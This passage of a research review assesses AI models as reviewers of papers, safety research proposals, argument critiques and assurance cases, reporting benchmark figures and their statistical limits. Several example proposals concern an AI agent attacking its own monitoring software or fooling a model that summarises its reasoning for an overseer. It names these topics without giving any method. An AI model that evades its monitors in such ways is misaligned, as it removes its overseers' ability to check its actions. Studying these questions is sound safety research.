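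OpenAI's o3 did best, with hits on 48% of papers when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the source text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 39% on PDFs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 11% because it often reported no problems. The judges accepted only about 30% of o3's criticisms as correct. The hit rate depends heavily on the judge. With Gemini as the only judge, o3's hit rate on PDFs would have been 80%, compared with 50% when o3 judged its own answers.

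Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, obtained much lower figures from 83 papers containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. The best model, again o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its criticisms matched a known error. The 21.1% is low partly because 27 of the errors were duplicated images, and o3 found none of them. It found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs when given four attempts. The 6.1% may understate o3's accuracy, because some of the unmatched criticisms could be right.

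In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same reviewing system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, on planted and confirmed errors. The system caught more than 70% of planted contradictions of a paper's main claims when the team pooled four reviews. On withdrawn papers from Zhang and Abernethy's collection, it identified the authors' stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% if similar complaints also counted.

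Some of this gap comes from the choice of papers, since the planted contradictions were in AI papers and most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to match reliably. But real errors are probably also harder to find. A planted error usually conflicts with text that the experimenter left alone. If someone changes "increases" to "decreases" in a paper's main claim, the results section still reports an increase. An author who believes a false lemma writes the rest of the paper to agree with it, so nothing else in the text contradicts it. Authors also reread their papers many times and fix most of the obvious mistakes, so the errors that remain are harder to notice. I would therefore treat detection rates for planted errors as optimistic estimates for real ones.

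The instructions probably also matter. With o3 as the only judge, o3 found the stated error in about half of the withdrawn papers when asked to list critical problems. The figure was 16% for Teo and colleagues' system, which was writing a general review. The two tests used different models, so the prompt can't explain the whole difference.

These three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do considerably better. We can't use the planted-error tests to determine how much better, because a model can improve at finding inconsistencies in a paper without improving at finding mistakes that are consistent with the rest of it.

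Teo and colleagues confirm that authors can also deliberately mislead AI reviewers, so a detection rate measured on honest mistakes may not hold for a paper whose author wants to hide a flaw.

### What the conference's survey measured

AAAI-26 invited authors and reviewers to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the research design (0.49) and thoroughness (0.48).

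They did worse on the other three. Respondents thought AI reviews more often overemphasised minor issues (by 0.38 points), made technical errors (0.22) and gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). About half of the reviewers (49.4%) said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

The overall comparison partly reflects who answered. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they have reason to resent human reviews because those come with scores that can get a paper rejected. Biswas and colleagues report the results for authors and reviewers separately, and authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. Participation was voluntary, and the authors' 575 responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

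Even a representative survey would be weak evidence that the AI reviews were correct. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and nobody checked their answers against the papers. They can give a high rating to a false criticism that sounds expert, and they won't lower a review's rating for missing a flaw that they missed too. People may also rate longer reviews more highly. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews padded with useless text, and AAAI-26 respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long.

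### The randomized experiment at ICML 2026

ICML, another large machine learning conference, tested whether letting human reviewers use AI changes their reviews. One policy banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The experiment therefore did not test AI as a reviewer.

The authors of 16,877 papers had agreed to either policy. The organisers moved a random tenth of these papers to the ban, and Kim, Deng and colleagues compared them with the rest:

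| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher where AI was allowed, but adjusting for review length removed about half of the difference. The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy, and 940 papers had reviews from both groups. The two groups' scores for the same paper differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071, and area chairs' ratings of the two groups' reviews did not differ detectably.

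Many reviewers ignored the rules, which makes the effect of AI use itself harder to estimate. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using one in a forbidden way. Pangram, the detector that found AI-generated reviews at ICLR, classified 48.2% of sampled reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy.

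If the policy changed how only 13% of reviews were written, its effect on those reviews could be about eight times the average. The interval would then be consistent with AI use raising a score by up to 0.55 points. The survey suggests that the policy changed far more reviews than that, since 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI. On those figures, the most AI use could raise a score would be about 0.1 points.

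An average can also hide opposite effects on strong and weak papers. At ICLR 2025, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than unassisted ones only to weak papers. If AI use at ICML had raised low scores and lowered high ones, the scores would have been closer together, even if the average stayed the same. But the spread of paper scores was almost the same under both policies, with a standard deviation of 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 where AI was allowed.

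## Choosing between AI safety research proposals

A research proposal has no results to check, so the reviewer has to predict whether the work would succeed and whether the answer would matter. This is a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about it. Some researchers want AI systems to take over parts of safety research if AI development speeds up. A system that chose poor projects would waste months of work, even if it carried them out well.

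*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well current models choose between proposals. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal that an experienced safety researcher scored higher.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. The team started from 93 human proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and had the model infer questions that might have prompted them. The team then made some edits and additions by hand, ending up with 45 questions. The model drafted 80 proposals per question, and a series of mostly automated filters cut these to three, each about 250 words long. One of the resulting 135 proposals is about whether an AI agent could more successfully attack the software that monitors it after seeing traces of that software at work, such as delays.

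Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to a question:

1. Each of the four read the three proposals alone and scored them from 1 (typical output of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each person revised their own scores.
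3. The team compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

Comparing with the other pair is a sensible precaution, because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. This table shows how often that other pair's scores supported a preference. The first two figures for different questions combine the paper's separate results for each confidence level.

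| Preferences included | Proposals for the same question | Proposals for different questions |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 50% |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 51% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 54% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 64% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, gap of at least 2 points | 83% | 79% |
| Medium confidence, after discussion, gap of at least 2 points | 45% | 56% |

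Without the filters, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Even when a researcher with medium confidence scored one proposal two points above another, which is a large gap, the other pair of researchers was about as likely to contradict the preference as to support it.

Baig and colleagues also averaged each strongly confident researcher's original scores with their partner's, which gave 57% agreement, so discussion seems to do more than cancel out random errors. But the evidence is thin. One researcher, R1, made 30 of the 58 comparisons behind the 68% figure, and R1's agreement with the other pair rose only from 59% for all solo preferences to 62% for strongly confident ones after discussion. Most of the improvement came from six other researchers, who made two to eight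 comparisons each.

The benchmark includes only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, with a gap of at least two points. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that met these criteria, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, 74 of them between proposals for different questions.

These filters remove nearly all the close calls. After discussion, researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question, and only 19 passed the confidence and gap filters. About 72% of the scores they gave were a 2 or a 3, but no pair in the benchmark compares a 2 with a 3. TASTE therefore doesn't measure how well a model judges the middle tier, the items near a cut-off that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. These data couldn't support such a test anyway, because if researchers agree with one another half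 of the time, a model with perfect judgement would also match their labels about half of the time.

### What 60% of 92 pairs can establish

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Both the model and the benchmark come from Anthropic. The models received the researchers' scoring instructions and judged each pair in both orders, with and without the question that had prompted the proposals. The overall score combines all of these answers.

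| | All 92 pairs | Different questions, questions shown | Same question, question shown | Same question, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
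| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5 is at the top of that range, and the other 18 models are inside it. A single guesser would do as well as Fable 5 about 3% of the time, but the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about 40% of the time. The 19 models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 5.2 for pure guessing.

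There is other evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. On the 74 pairs from different questions, it scored 69% when it saw the questions. Guessing would do that well only about once in a thousand attempts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because 69% is the highest of many figures for different models and subsets. Fable 5 also improved between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, from 48% to 60% overall when it compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats. Fable 5 probably has some real ability at this task, but a gain of 12 points is only about 11 pairs.

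The pairs also contain less information than independent pairs would, because many of them share a proposal. A two-point gap is impossible between a 2 and a 3, so every pair includes a proposal that its rater scored 1, 4 or 5. Only 14 of the benchmark's 50 proposals have such a score, and a model that misjudges one of them can get up to ten pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs that remain without the four most frequent proposals, Haiku 4.5 falls from 56% to 40% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The estimate for researchers drops to about 70%, so their lead over Fable 5 shrinks from 17 points to 8, and 52 pairs are too few to establish a lead that small.

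The 77% estimate is uncertain. Often nobody in the opposing pairs had scored both proposals, so the team drew one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. Some people score more harshly than others, which adds noise and probably makes the estimate too low. Where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but Baig and colleagues could check only 50 pairs this way. The estimate also ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were dropped to meet the cap. Researcher R1 supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how closely its judgments match that one person's.

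I would not rank the models on these results. In the main test, the models had to predict a particular researcher's scores. When asked for its own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, above Fable 5's 60%, and so did Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

### Pairs on which the researchers agreed

Poor labels might explain the low scores. If a label reflects one researcher's eccentric opinion, a model with good judgement should disagree with it. An appendix to the paper tests this by dividing the pairs by whether most of the opposing researchers' scores supported the label. Most scores supported the label on 63 pairs and contradicted it on 16. The other 13 pairs were evenly split or had no usable comparison.

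Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the 63 consensus pairs and 56% of the 16 contested ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched it on 57% and 56%. Reversing the labels of the contested pairs, so that the opposing researchers' view counts as correct, lowers Fable 5's accuracy over all 79 pairs from about 63% to 60%. Its low score is therefore not mainly due to bad labels, because it also missed more than a third of the pairs on which most researchers agreed.

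The split shows that 100% is the wrong target. A model that always sided with the opposing researchers would match the label on 63 of the 79 pairs, or 80%. A score of 60% is about a third of the way from guessing (50%) to 80%.

### Two errors in the models' choices

Some models' answers depend on which proposal comes first. For Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, swapping the order changed the probability it gave a proposal by 25 percentage points on average. Much of this was randomness, because repeating the question in the same order changed the probability by 16 points. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though averaging over the two orders should cancel a simple preference for the first or second position.

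The other error is that the models often judged how well a proposal answered its question, even though the instructions tell reviewers to assume that every proposal does so well enough and to judge the quality of the idea. Fable 5 classified the models' explanations and found that 42% were based mainly on the question when the two proposals shared one, compared with 5% when they didn't.

Many models did much worse than chance on these 18 pairs. Five leading models averaged 29% accuracy with the question visible and 47% without it, which is still no better than chance. Hiding the question helped 16 of the 19 models. One possible reason the question misled them is that automated graders had already removed proposals that strayed from it, so the remaining differences in fit may have little to do with quality. In ordinary use, though, someone who asks for ideas on a particular problem may want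 the model to consider fit.

The models may also base their choices on the wrong qualities. Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those judgments barely predicted the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' judgments of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51), but had almost no correlation with the models' own overall preferences. Asking a model which proposal is more novel might therefore work better than asking which is best, though someone would have to test that on new pairs.

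Examples of the researchers' past judgements helped some models and hurt others. The explanations suggest that models often used the examples to learn which techniques a researcher liked, a shortcut that would fail with a new kind of project.

### Why safety researchers disagree

The team recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
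| Different expectations, for example about whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In one case, R1 favoured a simple check of whether attempts to bypass a model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was a natural first step. R2 thought the idea lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. After discussing it, each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

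About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusing text or unfamiliarity with earlier work, and more time would probably resolve many of these. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models' answers were also brief, with the five models in the main comparison using fewer than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer on average. None of the models had web search, which made it difficult to notice when a proposal repeated published work, and the instructions penalise such proposals.

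The benchmark therefore compares quick human judgements with quick model judgements, and it's hard to predict whether humans or models would gain more from extra time. Longer reviews would also change the labels, so some model answers now marked wrong might turn out to be right. The team measured only what researchers thought of the proposed projects, so nobody knows which would have produced better research.

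The researchers also had the advantage of discussing the proposals with each other. Before discussion, preferences with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points matched the other pair's scores 59% of the time for different questions and 46% for the same question, which is no better than Fable 5's 60%. This comparison isn't quite fair to the researchers, because their noisy solo scores were compared with other noisy solo scores, while Fable 5 was compared with labels that discussion had improved. A better test would compare each researcher's solo scores with another pair's final labels, but the paper doesn't report this. So far, Fable 5 does worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals with a colleague, but it may not do worse than researchers working alone.

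### A blind trial with real competitors

In December 2025, the team entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for the January 2026 Anthropic Fellows cohort. The other proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two entries were the team's favourites from 40 that an earlier system had generated, with minor edits to their style. The team didn't tell the people choosing that AI had written them, and nobody noticed. One, about making models' written reasoning reflect how they reach their answers, came last out of 74. The other, about whether an AI agent could fool a model that summarises its reasoning for a human overseer, came 37th.

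The second proposal did respectably by ranking in the middle against professional researchers. But the team had considered both proposals among the best of the 40, and the selectors put the first at the bottom. With only two entries, this could easily be bad luck, but it is also consistent with the low agreement between researchers in the main study.

The team also had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. This doesn't show that the two kinds were equally good, because the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time. Judges who choose almost at random will produce a tie even if one kind is much better. This comparison had no discussion stage or confidence ratings.

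### Rating arguments instead of proposals

Models do better at judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects where nobody can look up the right answer. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the point it attacks is to the text and how successfully it refutes that point. Multiplying these two ratings gives the share of the original argument that the critique refutes. For example, a critique that half refutes a point on which half of the argument depends gets 0.25.

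One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique correctly objects to the second premise, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

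Despite such failures, the best models were far better than chance. The main measure penalises a model for preferring the worse of two critiques, in proportion to the difference between the expert's ratings. GPT-5's average penalty was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. A second expert still agreed with the main rater more closely than GPT-5 did. On 209 critiques that both experts had rated, the second expert's ratings differed from the main rater's first ratings by an average of 0.139 on a measure that combines the qualities, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Extra reasoning made little difference to the performance of the 2025 models. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

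Some of the models' success may come from recognising style. AI-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could get many comparisons right by guessing who wrote each critique.

Four to six of the experts rated 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours, which settled most of their large disagreements and left only three. The most common causes of the large initial disagreements were different interpretations of a text and different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute the text. Interpretation was perhaps also the biggest source of disagreements that were hard to resolve, but the experts could at least consult the text as they argued. By contrast, researchers in TASTE who disagree about whether a technique will generalise can't settle the question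 without running the experiment.

When two ratings of a critique's strength were both between about 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, the experts still sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a clear explanation. Unlike TASTE, this dataset keeps critiques with middling ratings, but its main measure gives little weight to mistakes about critiques with similar ratings.

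The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Disagreements among the experts suggest a practical maximum of about 85. The dataset makes up 60% of a broader index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Claude Opus 5 leads the index with 73.6, against an estimated maximum of about 91. On the critiques alone, the best models are still well below the maximum, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach it in about a year.

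Opus 5 leads on conceptual reasoning but scored 51% in the main TASTE test. Judging an argument and predicting a project's value may be different skills, or TASTE may be too small to detect Opus 5's ability. Reviewing a safety case involves a lot of judging arguments, because the reviewer has to decide whether an objection defeats an argument. But the conceptual reasoning dataset is scored by correlation, which ignores thresholds, so a model could score well on it and still dismiss objections that should have stopped a safety case from passing.

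## Checking assurance cases against written rules

Safety cases are a type of assurance case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is safe, secure or reliable enough for its purpose. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). A reviewer who has to find the argument in so much material may end up checking only its presentation. Engineers have therefore written criteria for reviewing assurance cases, and Yu and colleagues tested whether language models can apply them.

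### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical notation for assurance cases, draws the argument as a tree. Goals are claims, strategies explain how smaller claims add up to a larger one, and solutions refer to evidence. Here is an invented case for the doors of a train:

| Label | Element | Text | Supported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The doors do not injure passengers | S1 |
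| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each way a door can injure someone | G2, G3 |
| G2 | Goal | The doors stay shut while the train is moving | Sn1 |
| G3 | Goal | The doors do not close on a passenger | Sn2 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Report on lock tests in a moving train | – |
| Sn2 | Solution | Report on tests of the obstacle sensors | – |

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of such an argument. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, describe three common kinds:

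- A rebutting defeater casts doubt on a claim. G2 is false if a power cut releases the locks.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on evidence. Sn2 is worth little if the testers used sensors from a different train.
- An undercutting defeater casts doubt on an inference. G2 and G3 can both be true while G1 is false, because a door might open on the side without a platform.

The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the system, or record the doubt as a remaining risk.

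Faults in an assurance case can be structural or substantive. If someone deletes Sn2, G3 has no support, and if S1 points to a goal G4 that doesn't exist, the link is broken. A short program can find these structural faults from the labels and arrows alone. But if the tests in Sn2 used only thick metal bars, they don't show that a door will stop for a child's hand, so the evidence doesn't establish G3, even though the tree hasn't changed. To notice this substantive fault, someone has to read the test report and know what can get caught in a train door.

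### From review criteria to prompts

Yu and colleagues took four criteria from the GSN standard, which lists them in order of increasing difficulty:

- Argument comprehension: whether a reviewer can find the claims, the evidence and the links between them.
- Well-formedness: whether the tree has structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support.
- Expressive sufficiency: whether the wording is complete and unambiguous.
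- Argument criticism and defeat: whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion, and which defeaters apply.

For each criterion they wrote predicates, which are fixed forms with slots for the model to fill in. The predicate for a structural fault is Structural(E, D), where E is the label of the faulty element and D is its text. Two more predicates describe the problem and suggest a repair. If Sn2 were missing from the train case, a correct finding would look like this:

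```
Structural(G3, The doors do not close on a passenger)
Description(I1, G3, No evidence supports this goal)
Suggest(I1, G3, Add the report on the sensor tests)
```

The resulting prompt contains an explanation of GSN, the case as text and an instruction to give a score from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (full of errors). For well-formedness, it then gives the model six steps: list all the labels, mark any duplicates, report them in a fixed format, report structural faults, describe each problem and suggest a repair.

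These predicates are closer to a reporting form than to rules. Structural(E, D) prescribes how to write a fault down, but the model still has to decide what counts as a fault from a few sentences of description. A stricter rule would say that every goal needs something beneath it unless its author has marked it as undeveloped:

for every goal g: Undeveloped(g) or there is an x such that SupportedBy(g, x)

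An ordinary program could apply this rule to a tree of any size without missing a violation.

### 960 reviews and one rater

The experiment used five published cases with between 24 and 76 elements. The models reviewed four of them, and the fifth served as a worked example. The five included cases for part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving software, a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers, and an instant-messaging server. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed the four cases on each criterion, five times with each of three prompts, for a total of 960 reviews. The plain prompt gave only the criterion and its description, the second added the steps, and the third added the steps and the worked example with a human review of it.

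Yu and colleagues had no reference reviews to compare these with, because companies rarely publish such material. Two of the co-authors rated a sample of the models' reviews and agreed on guidelines, and one of them then rated all 960. The ratings, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), cover informativeness (how specifically the review explains itself), coherence (how free it is of invented or false statements) and usefulness to the developer. These are the averages over the four criteria, with the fullest prompt except in the last column:

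| | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness | Usefulness with the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Yu and colleagues average the three measures, which gives DeepSeek-R1 a respectable 1.95, but its usefulness was only moderate, and the other three models did worse. The fuller prompt made the reviews much more specific without making them much more accurate. GPT-4.1's informativeness improved from 3.2 to 1.3, while its coherence was 2.2 with either prompt. This is a problem because a developer will probably find a detailed false criticism more convincing than a vague one.

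The ratings also can't be used to compare the models with people, because the rater scored no human reviews. DeepSeek-R1's 2.7 for usefulness would be a very good result if an experienced assessor's review would have scored the same. All the ratings come from this one person, who helped to design the method.

The models' own scores were little help in deciding whether a case should pass. The averages all lay between 2.5 and 3.75, and DeepSeek-R1 was usually the harshest. Agreement between the four models, measured by a multi-rater version of kappa, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, which is close to chance. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in severity, because the measure counts a 3 and a 4 as disagreement even if two models rank the cases identically. But severity matters for a pass-or-fail decision. Yu and colleagues averaged the scores over all four cases, so the averages can't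 be used to tell whether the models marked down the cases with known faults.

All four models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer models have replaced them. Current models probably make fewer of the mistakes described below, so these scores are a poor estimate of what current models can do.

### Faults the models found and missed

The cases for the pump and the messaging server both used some labels twice, which GSN forbids. The models generally found at least half of the repeated labels but often missed some, though in one review GPT-4.1 found all five in the pump case. The messaging case also had goals without support because its authors had been short of space. The models overlooked some undeveloped goals, although GSN has a special mark for them.

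Two goals in the pump's assurance case had the same label, G3. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that nothing supported the first, which was to prevent overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported this too, but it also wrongly listed the second goal, on underdoses, as unsupported. Yu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the repeated label. In other reviews, models referred to elements that were not in the case.

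Finding half of the repeated labels is a poor result for a task that a simple program can do perfectly. A language model would be more valuable for finding substantive faults, but the models' reviews were less useful for that. On usefulness, where lower scores are better, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 for well-formedness and 3.0 for argument criticism, and GPT-4.1 scored 2.4 and 3.2.

The Baidu case cites logs of operational tests for two of its claims. One of DeepSeek-R1's defeaters was that the logs may not support those claims if they don't fully cover both design and operation. This is true, but a reviewer could say much the same about any evidence. DeepSeek-R1 had only the title of the logs, so it couldn't check whether they had this gap. The models also lacked the other supporting documents and often criticised references to them as vague. Yu and colleagues give this as the reason for the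 low usefulness on expressive sufficiency. A newer model given the same input couldn't check the documents either.

The study therefore tests whether the model detects structural faults, where the right answer is known. For faults of substance, it records only how useful one rater found the model's objections. A proper test for faults of substance would give the model the evidence itself and replace some of it with evidence that doesn't bear on the claim, as other researchers have planted errors in papers. These faults matter more for a safety decision, because a developer can easily repair a broken link before submitting a case, but a well-formed case that rests on the wrong tests could pass.

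### Defeaters written by models

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA looked for scientific support for using language models in this field. Yu and colleagues report that the two concluded that a definite answer needs more research. In the most informative experiments so far, a model writes defeaters, which an expert can accept or reject one at a time.

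In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, one for an adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors. In a later talk with the same title, Viger (2025) added that about 52% of the defeaters were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and that only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent. So most of the defeaters that the developers didn't confirm were at least intelligible.

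The 25% may underestimate how many of the doubts were valid, because the developers were judging doubts about their own arguments. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) warn in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that people who check assurance cases are prone to confirmation bias.

Eight practitioners also used the method while working on assurance cases, and they added about 32% of the model's defeaters to those cases. Humans alone identified about 23% of the defeaters in this study, and the model alone identified about 30%. If both figures are shares of all the defeaters found, humans and the model both found the remaining 47%. The model would then have missed about a third of the defeaters that humans found (23 of every 70), plus an unknown number that humans missed too.

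Viger argues that the model's mistakes are fairly harmless, because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. This holds as long as engineers search for defeaters themselves as hard as they did before. If they rely on the model's list, any defeater missing from it can give them false confidence. Engineers who have rejected three bad defeaters for each good one may also start to skim the list.

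Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on nine fragments of published cases for which experts had written defeaters. In one fragment, the claim is that a collider's interlock system will take less than 100 microseconds to pass on the loss of permission to run the beam. The experts' four defeaters for this claim include a power failure and a damaged connection. Two assessors rated the model's defeaters from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). The average was 4.72 when the prompt had neither an example nor background on the system, and 2.94 when it had one example. Adding background to the example worsened the average to 3.89.

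This study doesn't show how many of the experts' defeaters the model missed, because it compared the two sets by the similarity of their wording. "The signal is lost if the power fails" and "the signal is not lost if the power fails" have opposite meanings but almost identical wording, and two descriptions of the same fault may share hardly any words.

### How far human assessors agree

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far two reviewers agreed about the defeaters from the cruise control and collider cases. The reviewers had independently marked each part of a defeater as absent or unacceptable (0), generic (1), or specific and reasonable (2). These are the kappas:

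| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is wrong | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The two reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters (56%) when judging why each one mattered, slightly below the 57% expected by chance. Chance agreement is this high because each reviewer gave a 2 to at least two thirds of these defeaters. The two assessors in the GPT-4 Turbo study agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.54 on whether a defeater was reasonable.

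Rohlinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to give the same marks and report that it agrees with each reviewer better than the reviewers agree with each other. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers because it mainly uses defeaters on which they had disagreed. If one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, any third mark of 1 or 2 must match one of them. Marks chosen by coin toss would match each reviewer about half the time, for a kappa near 0. That would look much better than the reviewers' kappa of −0.50 with each other on why the cruise control defeaters mattered. On that question, the classifier's kappas with the two reviewers were −0.09 and 0.10, about what a coin toss would get.

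All of these figures describe agreement on single defeaters, so they don't provide a firm human baseline for whole cases. Agreement on whole cases could be much higher, since two assessors who argue about every detail may still both reject a case that has no evidence for its main claim. It could also be much lower, because small differences can add up. Suppose a sound case has 20 steps, and each of two assessors independently has a 3% chance of wrongly objecting to any given step. They agree on about 94% of single steps. If one objection is enough to fail the case, each assessor passes it with a probability of 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so they reach the same verdict only about half the time.

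Confidence in an argument also shrinks as the argument depends on more claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a case that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part has seven components, and all of them must hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a reviewer must be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be that confident in components that involve predictions. They also recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters.

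To make the probabilities less subjective, they propose using language models as the experts in a Delphi process, in which participants revise their estimates after seeing one another's. They value the method partly because others can reproduce its results. That would remove one source of disagreement between assessors, but the probabilities could still be wrong.

Without a firm human baseline, nobody can test a claim that a model reviews whole cases as well as an expert. For a baseline, several qualified assessors would have to judge the same cases independently, with the supporting documents, and record both a verdict and their objections. Some of the cases should contain substantive faults that the organisers planted.

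## Reviewing the safety cases of frontier AI developers

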